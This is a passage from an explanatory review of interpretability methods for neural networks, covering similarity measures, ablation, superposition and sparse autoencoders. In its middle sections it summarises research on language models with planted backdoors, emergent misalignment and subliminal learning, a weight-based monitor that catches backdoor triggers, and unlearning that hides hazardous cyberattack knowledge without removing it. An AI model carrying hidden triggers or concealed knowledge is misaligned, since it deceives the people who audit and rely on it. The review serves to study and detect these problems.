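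Kornblith and colleagues tested CKA on ten image networks that had the same design but started training from different random weights. For each layer, the most similar layer in another network should be the one at the same position. CKA identified that layer 99.3 percent of the time, compared with 1.4 percent for one version of canonical correlation analysis, an older measure that ignores stretching. They also used CKA to diagnose a network that was too deep. More than half of its layers were very similar to the last one, and the accuracy of linear classifiers trained on each layer stopped improving less than halfway through the network.

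CKA in this form is badly biased when there are few stimuli relative to units. Suppose two unrelated layers of *P* units respond at random to *N* stimuli. The dot product of two different stimuli is a sum of *P* terms that mostly cancel, so its size is around √*P*. The dot product of a stimulus with itself is a sum of squares, which can't cancel, and comes to about *P*. Both matrices therefore have large numbers on the diagonal, and these make the matrices look alike. A formula in Murphy, Zylberberg and Fyshe (2024), in *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks*, gives the expected score as about

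*P* / (*P* + *N* + 1).

For layers of 4,096 units, this is 0.98 with 100 stimuli, 0.80 with 1,000 and 0.04 with 100,000.

Brain studies usually have few stimuli, so Murphy and colleagues tested whether the bias affects them. They compared two image networks with fMRI responses to 720 images and with responses to 1,854 images recorded by MEG, which measures magnetic fields outside the head. Ordinary CKA rose over the networks' layers, which looked like the result for AlexNet, but it also rose when they shuffled the brain responses so that the responses no longer matched the images. For MEG, the shuffled and correct data gave equal scores. A debiased version of CKA, which removes the effect of the diagonal, gave zero for shuffled data, a small positive score for the correct fMRI data and zero for the correct MEG data. Khaligh-Razavi and Kriegeskorte used a different measure and checked their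 correlations against 10,000 shuffles of the image labels, so this artefact doesn't explain their result.

The debiased version errs in the other direction when a recording covers only a sample of the neurons. Chun, Canatar and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Neural Representation Alignment from Sparsely Sampled Inputs and Features*, calculated that it shrinks the true score by a factor of about

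1 / √[(1 + (γ₁ − 1)/*Q*₁)(1 + (γ₂ − 1)/*Q*₂)],

where *Q* is the number of recorded neurons and γ is roughly the number of dimensions that the full population's activity occupies. With 200 neurons from each of two populations and a γ of 300, two identical representations would score only 0.40. Since γ can differ between layers, the bias may also change which layer seems closest to the brain. Chun and colleagues developed an estimator that corrects for both stimuli and neurons and applied it to recordings from about 1,000 electrodes in each of two monkeys.

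Even without these biases, the choice of measure affects the answer. Ding, Denain and Steinhardt, in *Grounding Representation Similarity with Statistical Testing*, note that common measures disagree on whether networks that differ only in their random starting weights learn similar representations. *System identification of neural systems* (2023) tested CKA on simulated brain data, where the correct model is known. According to Murphy and colleagues, CKA identified the correct model reasonably well, but only under unrealistically ideal conditions.

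### Do vision and language models converge?

These biases also affect comparisons between artificial networks. The Platonic Representation Hypothesis, from 2024, holds that models' representations grow more alike as the models become more capable, even between vision and language. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, tested it on 204 pairs of a vision model and a language model. They gave 1,024 images to the vision models and the matching texts to the language models, then looked for the most similar pair of layers.

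More capable models tend to be wider, which raises CKA, and deeper, which gives more pairs of layers to choose from. A model with 24 layers and one with 32 have 768 pairs, and the highest of 768 chance scores will be well above the average one. To correct for both effects, Gröger and colleagues shuffled the pairing of images and texts many times and repeated the whole search each time. They took the score τ that only 5 percent of these searches exceeded as the new zero point (this τ is a threshold, not Kendall's correlation) and rescaled the real score *s*:

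*s*_cal = max(0, (*s* − τ) / (1 − τ)).

A raw similarity of 0.80 would become 0.20 if the threshold were 0.75.

This correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language models' capability ranking from 0.86 to 0.45. The correlation with capability stayed near 0.85 for another measure, which counts how many of an image's ten nearest neighbours in the vision model are also among the ten nearest neighbours of its text in the language model. Unrelated models would share only about 1 percent of these neighbours, however wide the models are. Thus, as models become more capable, they increasingly represent the same inputs as close to one another, but there is little evidence that their overall patterns of distances match. A comparison of language models with video models gave a similar result.

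### The Activation Atlas

In *Exploring Neural Networks with Activation Atlases*, Carter, Armstrong and colleagues (2019) drew a browsable map of what a layer represents, which a single similarity score does not show. They ran a million ImageNet photographs through InceptionV1 and, for each photograph, saved one layer's activations at one random position away from the edges. This gave them a million lists of up to several hundred numbers.

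A program called UMAP arranged the lists as points on a flat surface, placing similar ones close together. Carter and colleagues laid a grid over the surface and averaged the activations in each cell. They then used activation maximization to generate an image for each average, rewarding activations that pointed in the same direction as the average. They also labelled each cell with the output class it supported most, estimating this support by multiplying each activation by how fast the class's score changes with it.

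In a middle layer, 4c, one side of the map runs from animal heads through fur and legs to bare ground, then beaches and open water. Other regions contain people, text and fruit. ImageNet has very few categories for people, yet the layer represents them in many variations. Maps of different layers show how the network combines concepts. In layer 4c, sand and water are in separate places, and both support the class "sandbar". A late layer, 5b, has a single region that combines them.

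The UMAP settings and the grid size can change the map even when the network stays the same, and averaging can hide a rare pattern in a crowded cell. The map includes only activations that the photographs produced, and it does not show which units combine to produce them. Carter and colleagues could not align the maps of two layers or usefully compare those of two similar networks. The generated images also have the weaknesses of activation maximization.

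Still, the researchers used the atlas to find an error they could test. Among the activations that distinguish great white sharks from grey whales, one cell looked like the red stitching of a baseball, which resembles a shark's teeth and pink mouth. When they pasted a small baseball into a photograph of a grey whale, the network classified it as a great white shark. They tried ten such patches on 1,000 photographs each, and the network switched to the intended class for about two in five photographs. They had picked promising pairs of classes, so the rate doesn't show how often an atlas reveals such errors.

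## Checking whether a unit does what its responses suggest

Carter and colleagues tested their interpretation of a layer by pasting a baseball into a photograph. Researchers can also test an interpretation by changing the network. Recorded responses show what activates a unit, but not how the unit affects later layers or whether the network would perform worse without it.

### A selective unit that does not matter

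In the earlier example, two units separated dogs from cats only through the difference between them. Suppose the layer also has a third unit that responds to every dog and to no cat, and that the network calculates a score from all three:

score = 4 × unit 1 − 4 × unit 2 + 0.1 × unit 3.

The network answers "dog" if the score is positive and "cat" if it is negative.

| Photograph | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Score | Score with unit 3 at zero | Score with unit 1 at zero |
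|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dog, dark | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | −3.5 |
| Dog, bright | 9 | 8 | 5 | 4.5 | 4 | −31.5 |
| Cat, dark | 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −8 |
| Cat, bright | 8 | 9 | 0 | −4 | −4 | −36 |

Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, measured how selective a unit is for one class of images with the index

(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest),

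where μ_max is the unit's mean activation for the class that excites it most and μ_rest is its mean for all other classes. Unit 3 has the highest possible index, 1, and the other two units have 0.1.

Ablation means fixing a unit's activation at one value, usually zero, and measuring what changes. The network still classifies every photograph correctly when unit 3, the most selective unit, is set to zero. Setting unit 1 to zero makes it classify every animal as a cat.

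The result of an ablation also depends on the value at which the researcher fixes the unit. If unit 1 is fixed at its average of 5 instead of at zero, the network gets the bright dog and the dark cat wrong and the other two photographs right. Many researchers prefer the average because the unit may never be zero in normal use. Yet Morcos and colleagues found that fixing units at their averages did more damage than fixing them at zero. This may be because a rectified unit outputs zero for many images, so zero is a more typical value for it than its average.

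Forced activation means setting a unit to a high value to see what it can change downstream. If the experimenter raises unit 3 to 50 while the network processes a cat, the score becomes −4 + 5 = 1 and the answer changes to "dog". At 5, the highest value the unit reaches on these photographs, the score would be −3.5 and the answer would still be "cat". The unit can therefore change the answer for this cat, but only at values higher than these photographs produce.

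A researcher could have predicted most of this from the outgoing weights, since 0.1 is much smaller than 4. But in a deep network, outgoing weights show only the direct effect on the next stage, which later layers may amplify or cancel.

A unit can also have a large effect without being necessary. Suppose another network has two identical units that respond like unit 3, and its score is their sum minus 2, which is 8 for dogs and −2 for cats. Silencing one unit lowers the score for dogs from 8 to 3, but every answer remains correct. Silencing both makes the network call every animal a cat. Shone and Dunlap found that making a language model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, which suggests that language models have much redundancy of this kind.

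### Selectivity and importance in image classifiers

Morcos and colleagues ablated the units of three trained networks one at a time and compared the damage with each unit's selectivity. In a small network for handwritten digits, the rank correlation between the two was 0.095, so selectivity predicted almost none of the damage. In an 11-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the correlation was −0.428, so ablating the more selective feature maps tended to do less damage. Most of this negative correlation came from the early layers. In the later layers, and in a 50-layer network trained on ImageNet, selective feature maps were no more important than the others.

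They also trained 200 networks of the same design on CIFAR-10. As more units were silenced, the five networks that did best on new images lost less accuracy than the five that did worst. Networks that had to memorize random labels lost even more. A network that generalizes well seems to depend less on any one unit, so silencing one unit is a weak test of what the network uses.

A curve detector would score low on the index because curves occur in many classes, and so would a unit that carries a little information about every class. Morcos and colleagues got similar results when they repeated the analysis with mutual information, which can be high for the second kind of unit, but they did not test selectivity for features such as curves. *Selectivity considered harmful* (Leavitt and Morcos, 2020) describes a study in which ablating units selective for orientation hurt image classifiers more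 than ablating less selective ones, and another that found the same for linguistic features in language models.

Ablation also can't show whether a network had to develop selective units, because the other units learned their weights with the selective ones present. Leavitt and Morcos therefore intervened during training by adding the average selectivity of all units, multiplied by a factor α, to the quantity that training optimizes. A negative α discourages selectivity and a positive one encourages it.

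In a ResNet-18 trained on a reduced version of ImageNet, ordinary training gave an average selectivity of 0.35 and an accuracy of 51.6 percent. Reducing selectivity to 0.22 raised accuracy to 53.6 percent. At a selectivity of 0.12, accuracy was about the same as after ordinary training, and below 0.10 it fell. Encouraging selectivity lowered accuracy at every strength tested, to only about 25 percent at α = 5. In a smaller network for CIFAR-10, reducing selectivity by a factor of about 20 lowered accuracy by around two percentage points.

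The same selectivity might have shifted into weighted sums of units, where the penalty would not affect it. Leavitt and Morcos searched for the most selective weighted sum and found that its selectivity fell too. It hardly changed in the last two convolutional layers, which are close to the output, where a classifier has to separate the classes regardless of the penalty.

These experiments show that a classifier can work well with few class-selective units, but not that an ordinary classifier ignores the ones it has. Selectivity may also matter at only some stages of training. *On the special role of class-selective neurons in early training* (2023) reports that selectivity is important for learning during the first passes through the data.

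### Removing trees and adding doors

Overall accuracy can miss the effect of silencing a specialised unit. Feucht and Bau describe a unit in a scene classifier that responds to snow. Silencing it lowered accuracy on ski resorts by 9 to 10 percent. In a network with 365 equally common classes, a loss of ten percentage points on one class would reduce overall accuracy by less than 0.03 points, and small gains on other classes could cancel it out. Leavitt and Morcos cite a study in which ablating class-selective units reduced accuracy for particular classes, though not always the class the unit was selective for, and gains on other classes often left overall accuracy unchanged.

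Bau and colleagues used a more specific measure in *Understanding the Role of Individual Units in a Deep Neural Network* (2020). They studied a network that generates pictures of churches, often with trees in front, and ranked the units of one layer by how well their activation maps overlapped with the trees. When they silenced the 20 highest-ranked units, the number of tree pixels in 10,000 randomly generated pictures fell by 53.3 percent.

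The pictures still looked about as realistic as before. Walls and windows appeared where a tree had covered part of a building, so the network had apparently computed details of the building that the tree then covered. The label that Bau and colleagues had given these units based on their responses correctly predicted the effect. But nearly half of the tree pixels remained, so other units must also contribute to trees.

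They also switched on the 20 most door-specific units at chosen places in a picture. This could add a door to the wall of a building, but not to a tree or the sky. A unit's effect therefore depends on what other units are doing, so "these units draw doors" is an incomplete description, even though it is correct in many pictures.

The *Neuron Persona Library*, an unsigned website, applies forced activation to all 442,368 MLP neurons of Qwen3-8B, an open language model. A program added each neuron's output vector to the residual stream, once in the positive and once in the negative direction, and prompted the model each time with "Who are you?". Of the 884,736 replies, 34,220 (about 4 percent) described the model as someone or something other than an AI. For example, adding the vector of neuron 271 in layer 7 in the positive direction produced a reply in which the model called itself a smallpox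 virus.

These pushes were very strong. The program started with an added vector 1.25 times as long as the typical residual stream at that layer, and shortened it only if the reply was incoherent. As with unit 3 at a value of 50, a reply shows what a neuron's output vector can do to the model, but the neuron may never have that effect on ordinary text. The results also come from a single prompt, and another language model assigned all the labels. When the developers reran 580 clear cases with the prompts grouped differently for processing, 536 gave the same result.

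In Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026), Goel, Kauvar and Turner report preliminary evidence that a feature's connections to later parts of a model predict whether activating the feature will steer the model's behaviour.

### How much of a unit's effect comes from its strongest activations

Most descriptions of a unit are based on the inputs that activate it most. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect these inputs account for. They set each channel of a ResNet-50 to zero, one at a time, and recorded how this changed the loss and the correctness of the answer for every image in ImageNet's validation set. They then sorted the images by how strongly they activated the channel and added up the absolute changes.

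| Images, starting with the strongest activations | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 15 (0.03%) | 0.05% | 0.32% | 0.26% |
| Top 100 (0.2%) | 0.32% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 10% | 12% | 39% | 31% |
| Top 50% | 55% | 85% | 77% |

An image in the top 15 has on average almost nine times the effect of a typical image, but 15 images out of 50,000 still account for very little of the total. Weaker activations can also represent something different from the strongest ones. Channel 136 in the last group of layers responds most strongly to snow and skiing, and more weakly to dog-like animals. Someone who looked only at the top images would call it a snow detector and not learn that it also responds to these animals.

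Adding up increases and decreases in loss as if they were the same probably makes the effect look more evenly spread than it is. If ablating a channel raises the loss slightly on one image and lowers it slightly on another, both changes add to the total, although they cancel out in the network's average performance. Thousands of such tiny changes can add up to more than a few large ones.

Tigges and colleagues reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a language model, whose predictions became only slightly worse when they removed most of the activations in its chosen experts. The two experiments measure different things. Tigges and colleagues kept the strongest neurons for each token and removed all the others together, so small effects could cancel. Oikarinen and Weng tested which images each channel affected, one channel at a time. A neuron can also be among the strongest for a particular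 token even if its activation is modest compared with its activations on other tokens. The networks differ too. A gated neuron in a language model is close to zero on most tokens, whereas a channel averaged over a whole photograph is usually active to some degree. A researcher who wants to describe only strong activations should therefore first measure their share of the effect in the network being studied.

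### Rebuilding the curve detectors from their weights

When an explanation names the steps of a computation, researchers can try to build the computation from those steps, which is a harder test than ablation. Cammarata and colleagues did this in 2021 for the curve detectors of InceptionV1, whose tuning they had measured the year before.

They first examined the weights. An arc that bulges upward rises on the left, runs level at the top and falls on the right. At each of these places, a detector for this arc receives positive weights from units that respond to lines or simpler curves in the matching direction, and negative weights from units that respond to conflicting directions. Detectors for other orientations have roughly the same pattern of weights, rotated. The weights therefore explain why the detectors respond to curves and why their tuning curves resemble one another.

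Cammarata and colleagues then set the weights of a small network by hand according to these rules, without any training. Its units responded to curves much like the trained ones. This rules out the possibility that the explanation only sounded plausible, because rules that missed a main step would not have produced working detectors. The trained network may still contain something else, and these units are among the easiest to study because they are few, they lie in early layers, and their weights are related by a simple rotation rule.

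### Tests on systems with known workings

Nobody has a complete account of how a large trained network works, so it is hard to tell whether a method has found the right explanation or just an attractive one. In *Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?*, Jonas and Kording (2017) tried neuroscientists' methods on a device that engineers understand completely, the MOS 6502 processor. It was used in the Apple I computer, and a nearly identical chip ran the Atari game console. Enthusiasts had photographed the chip and reconstructed all 3,510 transistors and their connections, so Jonas and Kording could simulate it exactly while it ran the games *Donkey Kong*, *Space Invaders* and *Pitfall*. The simulation produced about 1.5 gigabytes of noise-free recordings per second.

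"Could a Neuroscientist Understand a Microprocessor?" removed one transistor at a time from a simulated chip and checked whether each of three games still started. Removing any of 1,565 transistors had no effect, removing any of 1,560 others stopped all three games, and removing any of the remaining 385 stopped only one or two. Those 385 carry out simple operations, such as parts of an addition, that one game happens to need and another does not. It would therefore be a mistake to call some of them "*Donkey Kong* transistors", as the usual logic of such experiments would suggest.

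Tuning curves were also misleading, because some transistors' switching varied strongly with the brightness of the latest pixel on the screen although they had no direct role in setting it. An analysis of the wiring sorted the transistors into several types, but the chip has only one physical type. Jonas and Kording conclude that the methods found real structure in the data but did not recover the organisation an engineering student learns, with registers, an arithmetic unit and a cycle of reading and executing instructions.

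The comparison is harsh partly because a game uses most of the processor at once, which makes it a poor stimulus for isolating a function. Jonas and Kording suggest that removing transistors would have been more informative if the chip had repeated a single mathematical operation. A processor also differs from a brain or a trained network, in which many units contribute to an answer and losing one rarely makes the whole system fail.

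Lindsay therefore considers artificial networks better for testing these methods. Their units roughly resemble biological neurons, and they learn a task instead of following an engineer's plan. Lindsay proposes that a researcher apply a method to a trained network, derive a hypothesis about how the network works, and test a prediction of that hypothesis with a new experiment on the same network. The method counts as successful only if the prediction is correct. Lindsay sees an advantage in nobody knowing the answer beforehand, because people who know it may unintentionally steer an analysis towards it.

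Lindsay's essay also reviews earlier tests by others. Single-unit selectivity did badly in these tests, as in the work of Morcos and colleagues. Representational similarity analysis compares the distances between stimuli, but a study of recurrent networks found that these distances depended partly on properties of the network unrelated to its function.

More recent tests use language models in which researchers have deliberately planted a behaviour. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained one copy of a model to translate an activation into text and another copy to reconstruct the activation from that text. They then gave this tool to AI agents to investigate an intentionally misaligned model from start to finish. Agents with the tool did better than agents with the baseline methods,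 and could succeed even without the misaligned model's training data. However, an agent can pass this benchmark by finding out what is wrong with the model without finding the mechanism, and the tool's training does not directly reward faithful explanations.

Planted backdoors can be used to test whether a signal that predicts a model's behavior can also be used to control it. A model with a backdoor behaves normally until its input contains a secret trigger. Anthropic had earlier used a handful of simple questions to build a probe for models already known to have a backdoor, which predicts from the activations whether the model will misbehave on a given input. In *Ghost Hunt* (2026), Harabor, Ye and colleagues used the same questions to build a steering direction, and tried to switch off the backdoors in 16 models with up to eight billion parameters. Steering along this direction worked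 no better than steering along random ones. A direction built from the trigger itself did better, but someone who downloads a suspicious model doesn't know the trigger. Harabor and colleagues also found that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage steering does to a model's written answers.

*Watch the Weights* (2025) describes a way to search for planted behaviour without knowing in advance which inputs trigger it. The method subtracts the original model's weights from those of the finetuned model and finds the directions in which they differ most. A monitor then checks whether the model's activations line up with these directions during use. In the best case, this stopped every backdoor attack and raised false alarms on fewer than 1.2 percent of harmless inputs. The method requires the weights of both models.

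### Presenting stimuli and tracing circuits

A search through the weights can find a connection that no stimulus in a dataset would reveal, but the number of connections is a problem. If neuron *i* of a language model has the activation *a*ᵢ and the output vector *v*ᵢ, it directly changes the weighted sum of a later neuron with input weights *w*ⱼ by

*a*ᵢ (*w*ⱼ · *v*ᵢ),

leaving out the rescaling step between layers and any route through other layers. Qwen3-8B has 36 layers of 12,288 neurons, which gives about 95 billion pairs of neurons in different layers. The weights show how strong each of these connections could be, while the activations determine which of them matter for a given text.

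In circuit tracing, a researcher picks a single prompt, records which units or learned features are active, and calculates how much each contributes to later ones and to the model's answer. These contributions form a graph of the steps that led to the answer. The researcher can then suppress a step and check whether the answer changes as the graph predicts. Many versions trace learned features instead of neurons because a graph of features usually has fewer parts and its parts are easier to name.

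| | Presenting many stimuli | Tracing a circuit |
|---|---|---|
| What it finds | What excites a unit, and how often | What drives a unit in one case, and what uses its output |
| What it misses | The unit's effect, and inputs absent from the dataset | How the unit behaves on other prompts |
| Main cost | Computing time, shared by all units | Human effort for each prompt |

Understanding a traced circuit takes far more effort than describing a neuron. Choi and colleagues described every neuron of Llama-3.1-8B for 4.6 cents each. In 2025, Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* reported that it takes a person a few hours to understand a traced circuit, even for prompts of only tens of words. It also warned that some of what the graphs show may come from the tools rather than the model. This risk is greatest when a second network of learned features replaces part of the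 original, because the graph then describes the replacement.

The two methods work best in sequence. Researchers can first use stimuli to find, with little computation, which of several hundred thousand neurons are worth studying, then use tracing to test whether a particular neuron contributes to a particular answer. Tigges and colleagues took this approach when they grouped a neuron's uses by the circuits it takes part in.

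### Neurons as detectors, controls and clues

Another way to check an interpretation is to see whether it is useful. In November 2026, Shone and Dunlap tested whether neurons chosen on the basis of what they appear to represent could replace trained tools such as sparse autoencoders, probes and steering vectors. Those tools require a learned set of features or labelled examples, whereas a model's own neurons are available without further training. A Claude agent or a simple similarity search picked the neurons.

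The neurons were usually worse than trained classifiers at detecting harmful text, but adding a chosen neuron's output vector to the residual stream steered the model's behaviour about as well as trained methods did. This may be because a detector has to respond to nearly all examples of a harmful topic, which may be spread over many neurons, while steering needs only one vector that pushes the model in the right direction.

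To audit finetuned models, Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron with the same neuron in the original model. The finetuned models had backdoors or other planted problems. Some showed emergent misalignment, in which training on a narrow kind of bad behaviour makes a model misbehave more widely. Others had undergone subliminal learning, in which a model picks up a trait from another model's output even though the text seems unrelated to that trait. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, and Shone and Dunlap also built methods that find them from the weights. Finetuning mostly reused functions the neurons already had, so descriptions written for the original model remained useful.

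Shone and Dunlap applied the same comparison to models that other developers had trained to forget hazardous knowledge about cyberattacks. These models do worse on a set of test questions, as intended. But most of the training methods they examined appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and the methods whose effect carried over to new questions seemed to work somewhat like a backdoor, with the topic of the question as the trigger. *Watch the Weights* supports this by showing that steering other models along the directions that training had changed could make a model give "unlearned" information again.

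## Whether single neurons are the right unit to study

By 2023, much of the field had decided that single neurons were the wrong unit to study, and researchers were training second networks to find better units. Few researchers would have chosen neurons for auditing a model. In October and November 2026, researchers at Goodfire and Anthropic argued that the field had given up on neurons too early.

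### Cat faces and car fronts

The best-known evidence against studying single neurons is a neuron in a late layer of InceptionV1. Olah, Cammarata and colleagues reported in *Zoom In* (2020) that it responds to cat faces, cat legs and the fronts of cars. Images optimized to activate the neuron showed whiskers and eyes, furry legs and shiny car bodies, so they saw nothing that the three had in common. Researchers call a neuron polysemantic if it responds to several seemingly unrelated things.

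Individual neurons seemed to be harder to interpret in language models. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Anthropic, 2023) describes one neuron in a small model that responded to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. A rater scored that model's neurons for interpretability out of 14. Cammarata recalls that the median neuron scored 0, meaning the rater could not form any hypothesis about it.

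Polysemantic neurons are a practical problem. When the InceptionV1 unit is active, an observer can't tell whether the network has detected a cat or a car, and silencing the unit to interfere with one may also interfere with the other. There are two explanations for such a unit. It may respond to a shared property that researchers have missed, in which case they only need a better description. Or the network may use one unit for unrelated things because it has too few units to represent them separately, in which case no short description of the unit exists. Most of the dispute is about which explanation is right more often.

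### Three features in two units

Anthropic's work on its model Claude 3 Sonnet, published in Transformer Circuits Thread in 2024, starts from two hypotheses. The first is the linear representation hypothesis, that a network represents each meaningful feature as a direction in its activations. The second is the superposition hypothesis, that a network with too few neurons to give each feature its own can still store them all by letting these directions overlap.

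Suppose that a layer has two units and has to represent three features: a cat face, a car front and a piano. It can give them directions that are 120 degrees apart:

*d*_cat = (1, 0), *d*_car = (−0.5, 0.87), *d*_piano = (−0.5, −0.87).

A later unit reads a feature from the activations *h* by computing max(0, *d*·*h*).

| In the image | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Cat readout | Car readout | Piano readout |
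|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Car | −0.5 | 0.87 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Piano | −0.5 | −0.87 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Cat and car | 0.5 | 0.87 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

When only one feature is present, all three readouts are correct. Any two directions have a dot product of −0.5, so the absent features get negative values, which the later unit turns into zero. When a cat and a car are both present, each halves the other's readout. If all three features are present, they cancel to (0, 0) and the network can't detect any of them.

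A researcher who recorded only unit 1 would find negative activations for both cars and pianos. The unit is polysemantic, even though the network always distinguishes the two and each direction represents only one concept.

The scheme works only for features that rarely occur together. If each of the three appears independently in 1 percent of images, only about 1 percent of the images that contain any of them contain more than one. If each appears in half of all images, 57 percent do. In a larger layer of 4,096 units, two random directions typically have a dot product of only about 0.016 (one divided by the square root of 4,096), so the layer can hold far more than 4,096 features with little interference between any two.

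Small networks learn to represent more features than they have neurons. *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, an essay for general readers, describes how two neurons can represent five concepts. It also describes an Anthropic experiment in which a very small network had to remember 400 features with 30 neurons. The researchers made the features themselves, so they knew that there were more features than neurons, but nobody has a list of the features in a large network.

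### Searching for better directions

If superposition is common, some directions should be easier to interpret than the neurons. Random directions are a poor test of this. In AlexNet, replacing the units with random mixtures of them left 80 percent fewer distinct concepts. *Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (2017) reports that the loss grew as the units were rotated further, and that it also occurred in versions of AlexNet trained on two other image collections. This shows that the units are easier to interpret than typical directions, but some directions could still be easier to interpret than the units.

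Klindt, Sanborn and colleagues (2023), in *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems*, searched for better directions in a 256-neuron early layer of a ResNet-50. They presented photographs from CIFAR-10, used the K-means algorithm to group those that produced similar patterns of activation, and took the centre of each group as a direction. For each direction, they took the five photographs that activated it most and used another trained network to measure how similar these looked on average.

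The K-means directions scored higher than the neurons. Their responses to less extreme photographs were also easier to predict, and this advantage was clearest when the prediction was based on colour and smaller when it was based on the kind of object. When Klindt and colleagues split the neurons into a more interpretable half and a less interpretable half, they found better directions within each half. A sparse combination of neurons could be more interpretable than any neuron in it, an effect they call feature synergy. They got broadly similar results with three sets of recordings from biological neurons.

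However, the comparison is biased towards K-means. K-means groups photographs with similar activations, so the photographs that most activate one of its directions will tend to come from one group, whereas training shaped the neurons for a different purpose. In BERT, even random directions had top examples that looked orderly. Klindt and colleagues also did not test whether later layers use these directions, and their similarity score matched human judgments well only in early layers.

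*Identifying and interpreting tuning dimensions in deep networks* (Dey, Taylor and colleagues, 2020) looks for properties that explain the activity of whole groups of neurons. It records activations in the same way as the Activation Atlas and compares several ways of finding directions. Principal component analysis (PCA) finds perpendicular directions along which the activations vary most. Independent component analysis (ICA) looks for directions whose values are statistically independent, and these need not be perpendicular.

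Dey and colleagues first tried these methods on 28 artificial filters whose properties they knew. ICA recovered the width, angle and phase of the stripes that the filters respond to, while PCA missed the angle. In the first layer of InceptionV1, ICA found all seven properties they expected, and PCA found five. But their list of seven came from an earlier study of the layer's individual neurons, so in this case ICA found the same properties as studying single neurons did.

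A later version of the paper, titled *Neuron-based explanations of neural networks sacrifice completeness and interpretability*, compares neurons and principal components in AlexNet. The most important components accounted for more of the network's activity than the most important neurons, and people found them easier to interpret. The first result is expected because PCA chooses directions that capture as much variation as possible. The second is stronger evidence against using neurons as the unit of study. It doesn't show superposition, though, because principal components are perpendicular, so a layer can't have more of them than it has neurons.

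### Learning a larger set of features

A sparse autoencoder can look for more features than there are units. It has two parts, an encoder and a decoder. For a list of activations *h*, the encoder calculates how active each feature is,

*z* = max(0, *W*_enc *h* + *b*_enc),

and the decoder tries to rebuild the activations from these values:

*ĥ* = *W*_dec *z* + *b*_dec.

Each column of *W*_dec is the direction of one feature. Training adjusts both parts to minimize

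|*h* − *ĥ*|² + λ Σ *z*ᵢ.

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total activity of the features, which pushes most of them to zero for any one input. Some later designs instead limit how many features may be active.

In the example with two units, the penalty helps the autoencoder find the right directions. Suppose it has learned one feature for each of the directions (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1). It can rebuild the activations for a car exactly, but needs two features with a total activity of 0.5 + 0.87 = 1.37. A feature along the car's direction would need an activity of only 1. Over many images, the three original directions therefore give a lower loss.

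But the penalty also distorts the reconstruction. If only the cat feature is active, with activity *z*, the loss for a cat is (1 − *z*)² + λ*z*, which is lowest at *z* = 1 − λ/2. With λ = 0.1 the feature's activity is 0.95 instead of 1, and with λ = 2 it is zero. A researcher has to choose how much accuracy to give up for a sparser description, and no λ is correct for every purpose.

The autoencoders grew quickly. For *Towards Monosemanticity*, Anthropic recorded eight billion lists of activations from a layer of 512 neurons and trained autoencoders with between 512 and 131,072 features, focusing its analysis on one with 4,096. A year later, Anthropic's autoencoders for the middle layer of Claude 3 Sonnet had about 1 million, 4 million and 34 million features. In each, fewer than 300 features were active on a typical token, and these accounted for at least 65 percent of the variance in the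 activations. About 65 percent of the features in the largest autoencoder were never active in a sample of ten million tokens.

### Doubts about the learned features

A sparse autoencoder returns a list of features whatever activations it receives, so researchers need to check that the features belong to the model. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares this problem to a 2009 experiment in which researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner and showed it photographs of people. The standard analysis found parts of its brain that seemed to respond to human emotions, because it made a great many comparisons without correcting for chance.

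Méloux and colleagues list sparse autoencoders among the methods that can produce plausible explanations of networks with random weights. Such a network has learned nothing, so any features the autoencoder appears to find must come from the data or from the autoencoder itself. Text consists of many separate things that rarely occur together, and a random network may preserve much of that structure. Some features of trained models clearly reflect something the model has learned, but the usual average scores often can't be used to distinguish these from the others.

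Méloux and colleagues recommend testing each finding against an explicit alternative, such as an untrained network. Findings about single neurons also need this check, because Zimmermann, Klindt and Brendel found units in an untrained ResNet-50 that scored above chance for interpretability.

Other critics compared autoencoders with simpler tools. In *AxBench*, a benchmark from 2025, prompting steered models better than sparse autoencoder features did, and simple differences between average activations detected concepts better. In March 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that linear probes were better than autoencoder features at detecting harmful prompts unlike those in the training data, and the team made autoencoders a lower priority. These tests involved concepts researchers had already chosen and labelled. A probe can't find a concept that nobody has thought of, so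 autoencoders may still be useful for exploring a model.

*Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform* questions the autoencoder method's assumption that the features a model uses in its computation form a dictionary from which one can rebuild all its activations. If they don't, an autoencoder could reconstruct a layer perfectly and still list the wrong features.

Bushnaq also warns against judging a reconstruction by how little it harms the model's predictions. Destroying 95 percent of the circuits in GPT-2 might change its output a great deal, but GPT-4 might still predict most common tokens with only 5 percent of its circuits. A reconstruction of a large model can therefore miss much of its structure while raising the loss only slightly. The argument applies equally to Tigges and colleagues' finding that removing most of a model's weak activations raised the loss by only 2.9 percent.

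### A second look at the cat and the car

Cammarata helped discover the evidence for superposition in InceptionV1 and now believes that the field, including those who discovered the evidence, misread it. The first example is the unit that responds to both cats and cars. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article on the essay, Cammarata concludes that the unit responds to a V shape found in both cat faces and cars.

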